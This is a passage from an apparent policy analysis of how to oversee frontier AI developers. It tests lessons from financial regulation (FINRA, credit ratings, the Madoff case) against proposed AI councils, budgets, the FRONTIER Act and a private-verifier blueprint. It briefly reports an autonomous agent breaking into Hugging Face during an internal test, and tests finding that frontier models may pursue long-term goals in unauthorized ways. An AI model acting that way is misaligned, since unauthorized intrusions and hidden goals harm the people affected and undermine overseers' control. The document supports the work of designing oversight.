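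None of these examples measures how much the public gained. Researchers can trace an argument from a consumer representative's submission to a final rule, but the regulator might have reached the same conclusion anyway. An advocate may also stop a bad proposal before anyone publishes it, leaving little evidence. The examples show more clearly which tools representatives used, such as time for research, a right to join hearings, and separate opinions.

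### Objections to adding another guardian

A new watchdog could be captured just as the regulator was. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Regulatory Path to Full Employment* raises this objection to the Sentinel with the question of who will regulate the regulators' own regulator. Levine's ban on industry pay would reduce the influence of money and careers, but not that of shared beliefs.

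Howard Davies, who ran Britain's financial regulator until 2003, thinks shared beliefs mattered more than Levine allows. In *Comments on Ross Levine's paper "The governance of financial regulation"*, he recalls that regulators, central bankers and politicians widely believed that markets corrected themselves. The market in credit default swaps, which pay out if a borrower defaults, grew from roughly $3 trillion when he left to more than $60 trillion by the end of 2006. Most regulators didn't think it was their job to ask whether firms understood what they were doing. Gill Marcus, then governor of South Africa's central bank, similarly saw no reason, in her reply to Levine, to expect a new agency to resist the optimism of a boom any better than existing supervisors had (Marcus 2010).

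A Sentinel full of economists and former bankers might well have shared that optimism. People from outside the field are more likely to notice what its members take for granted, if someone asks them. In *Financial Citizenship*, the anthropologist and legal scholar Annelise Riles describes how Japanese officials designed policies around "Mrs. Watanabe," an imaginary housewife who manages the family's savings, but almost never consulted the millions of real women in that position. A council can make the same mistake if it models how hospitals install updates instead of calling 20 hospitals to ask.

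Marcus also doubts that another layer of oversight would help, because regulators already had powers they didn't use. She would rather make existing bodies do their jobs. Davies points out that internal audits sometimes achieve this. His former agency published embarrassing reports on its handling of the insurer Equitable Life and the bank Northern Rock, and changed its practices as a result.

Duplication is less of a problem when the watchdog can't issue rules, because companies might have to answer the same question twice but would not face conflicting orders. Existing coordinating bodies are also poor substitutes for an independent watchdog. The Financial Stability Oversight Council, which Congress created in 2010 to spot dangers to the US financial system, consists largely of regulators, and the Treasury Secretary chairs it. Omarova notes that the heads of the agencies that supervised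 the failed banks sat on it in 2023. Its attention to climate risk has come and gone under the past three Treasury Secretaries, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council*. Its current chair, Scott Bessent, has called for looser regulation, CBS News reports.

The most serious objection to a watchdog without a vote is that officials can ignore it. According to ThinkAdvisor's *Who Will Regulate the Regulators* (2012), defenders of the Sentinel ask what would have happened if it had drawn attention to the FBI's 2004 report on mortgage fraud and the Federal Reserve's failure to respond. But the FBI had warned about mortgage fraud in public that year and the lending boom continued, so a Sentinel would have had to be more persuasive than the FBI. Omarova's account of 2023 raises the same doubt, because she writes that supervisors could plainly see the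 banks' problems and had the tools to act, but chose not to. A shortage of information doesn't explain that choice, though publicity might have changed it.

The example council's public-interest members have votes, so the other members can't simply ignore them. With staff and evidence, they could use those votes well, and the right to publish would help them when they are outvoted.

Davies also rejects the idea that experts can discover a single public interest. Many people thought risky mortgages served the public, because they let poor families buy homes. PropertyCasualty360's *A Seat at the Table* (2010) reports a related complaint that nobody elected consumer advocates. On the example council, nominations by affected groups partly answer that complaint. The five members also don't have to agree on what the public wants. A patients' representative and a small-business representative can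 publish different opinions, and each can say whose interests they have in mind.

### What the example council's public-interest members need

The budget below covers all five public-interest members and assumes that the council reviews 20 models a year. The cost of an AI engineer comes from Thomas's estimate. The other figures are rough assumptions that anyone designing a council should replace with local prices.

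| Item | What it pays for | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Members' time | Five half-time members at $150,000 each | $750,000 |
| Staff | Two AI engineers at $1 million each; a statistician, a security specialist, a lawyer and a field researcher at $250,000 each | $3,000,000 |
| Independent tests | Four tests at $500,000 each | $2,000,000 |
| Access to unreleased results | A secure reading room, computers and records of who read what | $500,000 |
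| Security clearances | Applications, training and a security officer | $250,000 |
| Dissents and written replies | An editor to prepare dissents and track replies | $200,000 |
| Total | | $6,700,000 |

This comes to $335,000 per model reviewed. If six companies split the bill equally, each would pay about $1.1 million a year, slightly more than one engineer costs.

A member who spends five days on each of the 20 models works 100 days a year, so the job should be half-time and paid. The six staff members should answer to the public-interest members, who would hire and dismiss them. If the council's chief executive controlled their jobs, the six might hesitate to criticize a report by the council's technical staff. The field researcher would find out how the people at risk live and work, for example by asking hospitals how long an update takes.

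Public-interest members and their staff should receive the same unreleased test evidence as the experts, at the same time. This includes failed tests, the raw records of attempts to get around the model's refusals, and a list of tests that the company considered but didn't run. Any two public-interest members should be able to demand a document or order one of the four independent tests, whereas a document request on the EU's scientific panel needs the support of 20 members.

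Companies will worry about leaks, and they have good reason to when the records contain working attacks. The engineers could read that material in the secure room and explain it to the members, who need to know how often an attack works and what damage it can do, but not how to carry it out. Anyone who leaks trade secrets or attack code should face dismissal and legal penalties.

**Security clearances.** Some evidence, such as intelligence about which criminal groups could use the model, may be classified. An investigation for a US top-secret clearance costs only several thousand dollars but can take many months, so new members should apply before their terms begin. The larger risk is political, because a president who couldn't dismiss a member could still cut off that member's access to classified evidence. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that nobody has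 a right to a clearance and left such decisions largely to the executive branch.

The council can limit the damage from secrecy by refusing to treat a company's confidential test results as classified and by requiring an unclassified summary of any secret evidence behind a vote. A member who loses a security clearance should keep their vote, and a cleared colleague should explain the secret evidence to them as far as the law permits.

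Any public-interest member should be able to publish a dissent on the day the council announces its decision. The company could ask for cuts within 24 hours, but only to protect trade secrets or details that would help an attacker. The council's security officer would decide, and the published text would mark each cut and give the reason. The hospital administrator could then write that the testers spent three days on banking software and none on hospital software, without revealing the flaws they found. If an attack later hit hospitals, everyone could see that the council had heard the warning.

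Public-interest members should have the right to written replies. Companies should answer their written questions before the council votes, and the vote should wait for the answers, up to a fixed limit. When the members make a broader proposal, such as testing all hacking-capable models on hospital software, the council should say in writing within 30 days whether it accepts the proposal and, if not, why. The supervisor should also explain itself in writing within 30 days when it overrules a delay that the members supported. A fixed deadline avoids the weakness in Britain's current rule.

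The law should set a minimum budget for this work, because the other ten members could otherwise cut it in response to dissents. If only $2 million a year were available, it would cover the members' pay, one engineer and one other staff member. The members could share the experts' reading room and keep their rights to see evidence, dissent and receive replies, which cost little. They would lose their independent tests and have to persuade three other members to vote for each test they wanted.

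## Testing which lessons from financial regulation hold for frontier AI

People who design AI councils often cite the history of independent majorities, industry levies, supervisors and outside watchdogs in finance as a reason to copy them. Some of these safeguards did not work very well for investors, and those that did may not work for hospital patients. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, warn that the US government builds up regulatory debt when it relies on laws written for other industries, and they would prefer a new expert agency. Such an agency could still learn from finance if its designers knew which lessons to trust.

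A designer can test a borrowed argument in three steps.

1. State the premise, which is whatever had to be true in finance for the argument to work.
2. Check that the lesson held in finance.
3. Check whether the premise is also true of frontier AI.

The rule that every brokerage must join FINRA depends on the premise that a broker who wants American customers can't operate out of FINRA's reach, which is mostly true. Thomas expects something similar for AI models that businesses rent through cloud companies, because a law could forbid those companies to offer an unapproved model. He concedes that no blocking technique will stop a determined person from using a foreign model. Compulsory membership would therefore cover most business use, but not a criminal gang that downloads a model from abroad.

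An argument that fails the second step may still be right about AI, but it needs some other support.

### How frontier AI differs from brokerage

| | US brokerage | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Companies overseen | About 3,200 FINRA members | A handful of developers |
| What examiners check | Capital, accounts and trades, against long-standing rules | Capabilities and safeguards, with tests that are still changing |
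| Secrets involved | Commercial secrets and customers' data | Also findings that governments may classify |
| Specialist staff | Mostly accountants, lawyers and data analysts | Engineers at roughly $1 million a year |
| Pace of change | Usually months or years | New models weeks apart |
| Worst harms | Mostly lost money, some of it recoverable | Possibly deaths, and models that nobody can recall |

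The small number of companies makes some kinds of oversight easier. A regulator could keep a team of examiners at every frontier developer, which would be impossible with 3,200 brokerages. But it also makes punishment harder. When FINRA expels a small brokerage, its customers can move to another, whereas AI developers know that shutting one of them out could disrupt thousands of businesses.

The difference in testing is harder to overcome. An examiner can check whether a brokerage has enough capital by comparing its books with its bank records, and a second examiner should reach about the same figure. These duties are settled, and FINRA's technology chief, Steve Randich, told a conference in October that they "don't change because of AI," according to IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI*.

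Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, say there is no settled science of testing frontier models. Models soon reach the top scores on a benchmark, which then can't be used to compare them. Testers often don't report how uncertain their results are, and a certificate can go out of date when the company changes the model. Two of the three worked on AI in government, Nguyen as chief AI officer of the National Security Agency and Tabassi as chief AI adviser at the federal standards institute.

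They also point out that FINRA examinations have not produced national security assets, whereas a report explaining how a model breaks into hospital software would be one. A body that held such reports from every lab would be a prime target for spies. They recommend deciding before testing starts which results to publish, which to share only with the lab and which to classify. Otherwise officials may classify more and more of the results.

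AI can also do harm before anyone releases it, whereas a brokerage's new product usually can't hurt customers until someone sells it to them. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the breach began during an internal test that used an unreleased model. The example council would have had no authority over that test because it can delay only releases.

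### Whether industry knowledge is indispensable

The premise of this claim in finance is that firms know things their regulator can't easily find out. That is often true, but the regulator can learn a lot by collecting the right data. FINRA searches exabytes of data for signs of fraud (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes).

Outsiders have sometimes found things that the industry kept quiet. In 1994 the finance professors William Christie and Paul Schultz examined 100 heavily traded stocks on Nasdaq, where dealers quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. For 70 of the stocks, dealers almost never used odd eighths, which kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at investors' expense. The dealers belonged to the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), FINRA's predecessor, which was supposed to police them. Christie and Schultz needed quote records and the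 skill to analyze them, but no help from the dealers.

The premise is stronger for frontier AI. Only the company knows how it trained an unreleased model, what its engineers tried and what went wrong. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, argues that existing government systems are not suited to detecting frontier risks or judging the labs' safeguards, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026). But the abstract cites as evidence of those risks tests by a British government institute, which found that frontier models may pursue long-term goals in unauthorized ways. A public body with access and skilled staff can evidently detect such risks.

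At Thomas's estimate, 50 engineers would cost $50 million a year. FINRA spends more than $1 billion a year, so cost alone doesn't make hiring them impossible. It would be harder to find 50 good engineers who would rather test models than build them.

Oversight therefore requires industry knowledge, but industry doesn't necessarily need votes to provide it. Thomas suggests two other ways to obtain it, though he would give companies votes as well. Companies could lend engineers to the committees that draft technical rules. Each developer would also name a safety officer, and these officers would form a committee that could warn the board directly. The example council could adopt both ideas without keeping any industry seats. The best remaining argument for the seats is that companies cooperate more willingly with a body they help to run, but this matters less if the law requires them to hand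 over their evidence.

### Whether an independent majority prevents capture

NASD's history is the closest thing finance has to a test of this claim. In 1996 the SEC censured NASD for failing to police the Nasdaq dealers and found that the dealers had too much influence over NASD. NASD agreed to give at least half its board seats to people from outside the industry and to spend another $100 million over five years on surveillance and enforcement.

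The change did not stop serious failures. In 2009 a committee of FINRA's board reviewed how the organization had handled Allen Stanford, who sold fraudulent certificates of deposit worth about $7 billion, partly through a member brokerage. The committee reported that the staff had received credible warnings from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005. Some examiners had doubted that they had authority over the certificates. An independent majority on the board could do little about warnings that the staff did not pursue.

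More recently, whistleblowers have accused FINRA of doing little about troublesome brokers at major firms such as JPMorgan Chase, according to Kahn. Brad Bennett, who once ran FINRA's enforcement department, has said its fines are too low and some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay several million dollars now and then than to follow the rules. A board could fix that by approving higher fines.

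FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted" as a warning to investors, but it labeled none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms in securities cases, used public records to identify at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. FINRA's rule gives a firm one chance to avoid the label by cutting staff, and SLCG's clients often sue brokerages, so this evidence is weaker than it looks. Industry does not have a majority on FINRA's board, so none of these criticisms depends on its having one. But several of the public governors whom Stoltmann and Edwards criticized in 2017 had close ties to finance, so the official public majority may have overstated the board's independence.

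Nobody knows how FINRA would have behaved with an industry majority, and it might have behaved worse. Thomas can fairly argue that independent governors are still a primary defense against capture, companies voting as a bloc, and a supervisor with political motives, even if they aren't the only one.

Requiring an independent majority assumes that people without financial ties can and will check the companies. That assumption is weaker for frontier AI, because few people understand the newest models without working on them, and the independent members may depend on tests that the companies designed. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy say that board composition alone has never secured independence. They cite no study that proves so broad a claim, but FINRA's record is consistent with it. A council should still have an independent majority, since the companies could otherwise outvote everyone else, but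 it shouldn't expect that majority to make up for bad evidence or timid staff.

### Whether industry can fund its own overseer

Credit ratings are the standard warning against letting companies choose and pay their own assessors. When a bank or company sells a bond, it usually chooses and pays a rating agency to estimate how likely the bond is to default. An agency that is too strict can lose the customer to a rival. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created to investigate the 2008 crisis, found that Moody's had given its top rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given that rating in 2006.

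The agencies also used poor models and assumed that house prices would not fall nationwide, so the crisis doesn't show how much of the error came from the fees. An earlier change gives a cleaner comparison. Moody's began charging the sellers of corporate bonds in 1970, but Standard & Poor's waited until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged the sellers, its ratings were higher on average than Standard & Poor's. After Standard & Poor's did the same, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

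Ratings were a problem because sellers could also choose who rated them. A brokerage must pay FINRA and can't hire a more lenient regulator instead. Industry funding is therefore less dangerous for a council with compulsory fees than for the private evaluators that AI companies hire. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that evaluators are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, 2026). In November an expert panel advised California to license evaluators and revoke the licenses of those that lose their independence. It also asked the state to consider assigning evaluators to companies.

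An experiment outside finance suggests that assigning auditors to companies could help. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment, run with the state's regulator, in which some factories were randomly assigned auditors who were paid a fixed fee from a common fund and had some of their readings rechecked. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most, and smokestack readings are easier to recheck than tests of an AI model's refusals.

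Because there are only a handful of AI companies, each would also have more influence over a regulator they funded. If 3,200 firms paid equal shares of a regulator's budget, each would contribute 0.03%, although large brokerages actually pay far more than small ones. With six AI companies, each share would be 17%. Thomas would reduce this influence by charging computing providers instead and setting upper and lower limits on the budget in law. But the cloud market is concentrated too. Google is both a large provider and a frontier developer, while Amazon and Microsoft have major investments in developers. The legal minimum would help more than charging computing providers, because no company could threaten to cut the budget below it.

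Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy would go further and keep industry money out of standard-setting. Companies would pay only for shared testing tools, and would have to commit money and access to their models together for several years so that they could not quietly withdraw either one. But neutral funding is scarce. Congress can cut its funding from year to year, and some of the foundations interested in AI safety have donors who own shares in AI companies.

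### Whether self-regulation works under a supervisor

Thomas and Google have a strong case for a supervised self-regulatory organization. It could pay engineers what they are worth, write rules faster than an agency and bind every developer. Thomas also expects companies to want their rivals examined. Each rule burdens some developers more than others, so some company will usually gain from its enforcement. If the organization still did too little, the supervisor could punish the developer directly.

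Google's plan to audit companies' procedures first, and to wait for common technical standards, also suits a field without reliable tests. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy recommend certifying procedures and continuous monitoring before certifying individual models. Critics and supporters of the FINRA model therefore agree on starting with procedures, but disagree about who should be in charge.

Financial self-regulation depends on the supervisor noticing when the self-regulator fails and correcting it in time. The SEC corrected NASD in 1996, but only two years after Christie and Schultz published their findings. Bernard Madoff ran the largest known investment fraud from a firm that both FINRA and the SEC oversaw. The SEC's inspector general later found that the agency had received six substantive complaints about his business between 1992 and 2008. A supervisor gives the public a second chance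 to catch a failure, but it can miss the same signs as the body it supervises.

Correcting a mistake late is worse when the harm is permanent. A court-appointed trustee has recovered more than $14 billion of the roughly $20 billion that Madoff's customers invested and lost. Nobody can revive a patient who dies during a cyberattack, or recall a model's weights after thousands of people have downloaded them. People who lose their savings or homes may never get them back either, but financial regulators can often reduce the damage afterward.

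Speed is also a problem. The SEC can take up to 240 days to decide on a contested rule from a self-regulatory organization, although some routine rules take effect immediately. At the 20 models a year assumed for the example council, developers would release about 13 models in that time. That pace is plausible, since Kahn's newsletter of July 21 alone reported new models from Google and the Chinese company Moonshot. An AI supervisor would need much shorter deadlines, or the power to approve temporary rules while it considered permanent ones.

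A federal supervisor would also need to understand what it was approving. Thomas says the SEC has unmatched experience with self-regulatory organizations but lacks the technical expertise and security clearances to evaluate models for cyber or biological threats. He would therefore build a new supervisor out of CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, though CAISI may have lost influence inside the administration. Any federal supervisor would also answer to a president who can dismiss its leaders.

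Thomas's argument about rivals is less convincing when there are so few of them. A developer that votes to punish a competitor may later need that competitor's vote, so the companies could learn not to punish one another. Independent members and a supervisor's threat to step in would make such an arrangement harder to maintain.

The labs' planned Standards Authority has no supervisor, and Austin thinks it is unlikely to get one. Austin argues that FINRA's self-regulation works only because the SEC oversees it, so FINRA's record is not evidence that the Standards Authority would work. According to 李, one person who has worked with the labs' existing industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, doubts that another organization will solve the problem. This person said that companies and policymakers sometimes create new bodies to respond to public worry.

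Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, takes a position between Thomas and Austin. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (2026), he accepts that a self-regulatory organization could be part of AI regulation but never all of it. This fits the evidence from finance, where FINRA works alongside the SEC, which can itself investigate and sue brokerages.

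### Whether a separate public guardian catches what insiders miss

The Sentinel and the Public Interest Council were never created in finance, so this claim has had no direct test. Two cases offer indirect evidence that outsiders can notice what insiders overlook or ignore. Christie and Schultz did so with Nasdaq, and publicity helped bring about an investigation. Harry Markopolos, an analyst at a competing investment firm, began warning the SEC about Madoff in 2000 and returned several times with more detail. The SEC opened an investigation in 2006 after one of the warnings but closed it without finding the fraud, which lasted until Madoff confessed in 2008.

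The claim depends on outsiders seeing enough to recognize a danger and on somebody then acting effectively. The Nasdaq quotes were available to researchers, but an unreleased AI model is not. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy note that evaluators now get access at each company's discretion, one release at a time and under a nondisclosure agreement. A guardian given access on those terms would see only what the companies chose to show it. Outside researchers can test a model freely once it is public, but that may be too late to prevent harm to the hospitals.

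A guardian with a legal right to see unreleased evidence could be valuable, especially for risks that insiders aren't looking for. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy predict that the public won't trust a body that measures only what companies and security agencies fear, while nobody examines effects on jobs, privacy or inequality. They would reserve seats for public-interest organizations and allied governments, and protect funding for research on people's rights. Their plan is therefore closer to the example council than the designs of Google, Hassabis or Thomas are, though they do not say how many seats to reserve.

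### Designs that rely less on a board

If board membership can't secure independence, a designer can divide the work so that less depends on any one board. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy would separate standards, infrastructure and evaluation, with different organizations and funders for each. Neutral funders would pay for the standards. An engineering group such as MLCommons, which already runs AI benchmarks, could maintain shared testing tools with the companies' money. Research institutions and civil rights groups would carry out the evaluations together. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy name RAND, for its classified research, and the Center for Democracy & Technology as possible partners.

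This separation would stop a company that pays for testing tools from also deciding what counts as safe. But someone must still combine the results and decide whether to release the model. Three organizations could each do their part well and still all leave the question about hospitals to someone else.

The FRONTIER Act is a bipartisan House bill. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the version introduced in July would have a new under secretary of commerce license and oversee private "independent verification organizations." A developer would have to retain one if, over three years, it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The verifier could see the developer's unredacted records at any time. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce,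 who could restrict the model for 45 days on a preliminary finding or 90 days on a final one.

The right to see records at any time is much better than access at a company's discretion. Supporters quoted by Capitol Releases also argue that verifiers can adapt in ways fixed rules can't. But the developer would hire its own verifier, as bond sellers hire rating agencies. Congress's audit office would report every year on the verifiers' independence, but this might reveal a problem without preventing it.

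Verifiers would also have to make a value judgment about whether a developer had reduced a model's risk enough for the expected benefits to outweigh it. For the hacking-capable model, they would weigh the security firms' gain against the danger to hospital patients, though nobody on their staff would have to represent either group. Under the bill, an attack would count as catastrophic only if a single incident caused at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, so many small attacks on separate hospitals might never qualify.

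Under the bill, federal officials could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through the Secretary's emergency orders. A federal version of the example council could not delay a model on those grounds unless Congress changed that part of the bill.

The FRONTIER Act is still a bill. Its sponsors introduced it on July 23, 2026, and the House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan, a Democrat, has been rewriting it and may go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. The July version would stop states from adding their own rules on the subjects it covers. Trahan released a summary on November 19 of a version that would let states keep stricter rules, but no new text had appeared by November 26, according to Broadband Breakfast.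 If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current session ends in early January, a member will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would give private verifiers a smaller role. The government would set minimum standards and, at first, do all the examining itself. Private verifiers would join later, and only for kinds of risk where the government had certified that enough capable verifiers existed. In the next phase, the government and a verifier chosen by the developer would each examine the developer. In the last phase, two verifiers would do most of this work, and the government would choose one of them.

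The blueprint separates two questions that the FRONTIER Act combines. Private verifiers could check whether a company follows its own safety framework, but only the government could decide whether the framework is good enough. To address the credit-rating problem, ARI would route fees through a fund that the regulator runs, rotate verifiers, and limit the share of a verifier's income that any one developer could supply. With six developers, that limit could not be very strict, because at 15% all six together could supply only 90% of a verifier's income, and it would need other clients. ARI would adjust the limit to the size of the market.

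Government examiners can be captured too. ARI models its examination teams on the Federal Reserve's permanent supervision of the largest banks. In 2009 the New York Federal Reserve asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to study why its supervisors had not done more before the crisis. He found that they often deferred too much to the banks, and one person told him that capture had set in within three weeks. Rotating the examiners, as ARI proposes, should help, but each new team will need time to learn how the company works.

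The choice between ARI's plan and Thomas's depends largely on whether the government can hire enough experts. ARI suggests using the special hiring and pay rules of a national laboratory, which, if it worked, would greatly weaken the main practical argument for a private organization. Thomas doubts that Congress will ever pay civil servants $1 million. If Thomas is right, ARI's examiners may be unable to judge the companies' evidence, and its plan has no private board to fall back on.

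Neither the FRONTIER Act nor the ARI blueprint reserves a vote for public-interest members. Both leave the final decision to officials, who answer to voters only through the president. The ARI blueprint limits those officials more, because its standards could never become less protective and an emergency order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

### How the five claims fare

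| Claim | In finance | For frontier AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry knowledge is indispensable | True, though data and skilled outsiders can replace some of it | Companies know even more that others don't, but they can share it without having votes | Holds |
| An independent majority prevents capture | NASD and FINRA still had serious failures after industry lost its majority | Fewer qualified independents, who may depend on the companies' tests | Fails as a guarantee; still worth having |
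| Industry can fund its own overseer | Compulsory fees support FINRA; ratings suffered when sellers chose and paid the agencies | A few companies would supply most of the money | Holds in part, if companies can't choose the overseer or withhold payment |
| Self-regulation works under a supervisor | The SEC corrected NASD, but late, and missed Madoff's fraud | No capable supervisor exists yet, and late correction may be useless | Holds in part; gives no support to a body without a supervisor |
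| A separate public guardian catches risks that insiders miss | Outsiders noticed real problems, but the SEC investigated Madoff after a warning and still missed his fraud; nobody built the proposed guardians | Outsiders can't see unreleased models without a legal right to do so | Holds in part, if the guardian has access and someone must respond |
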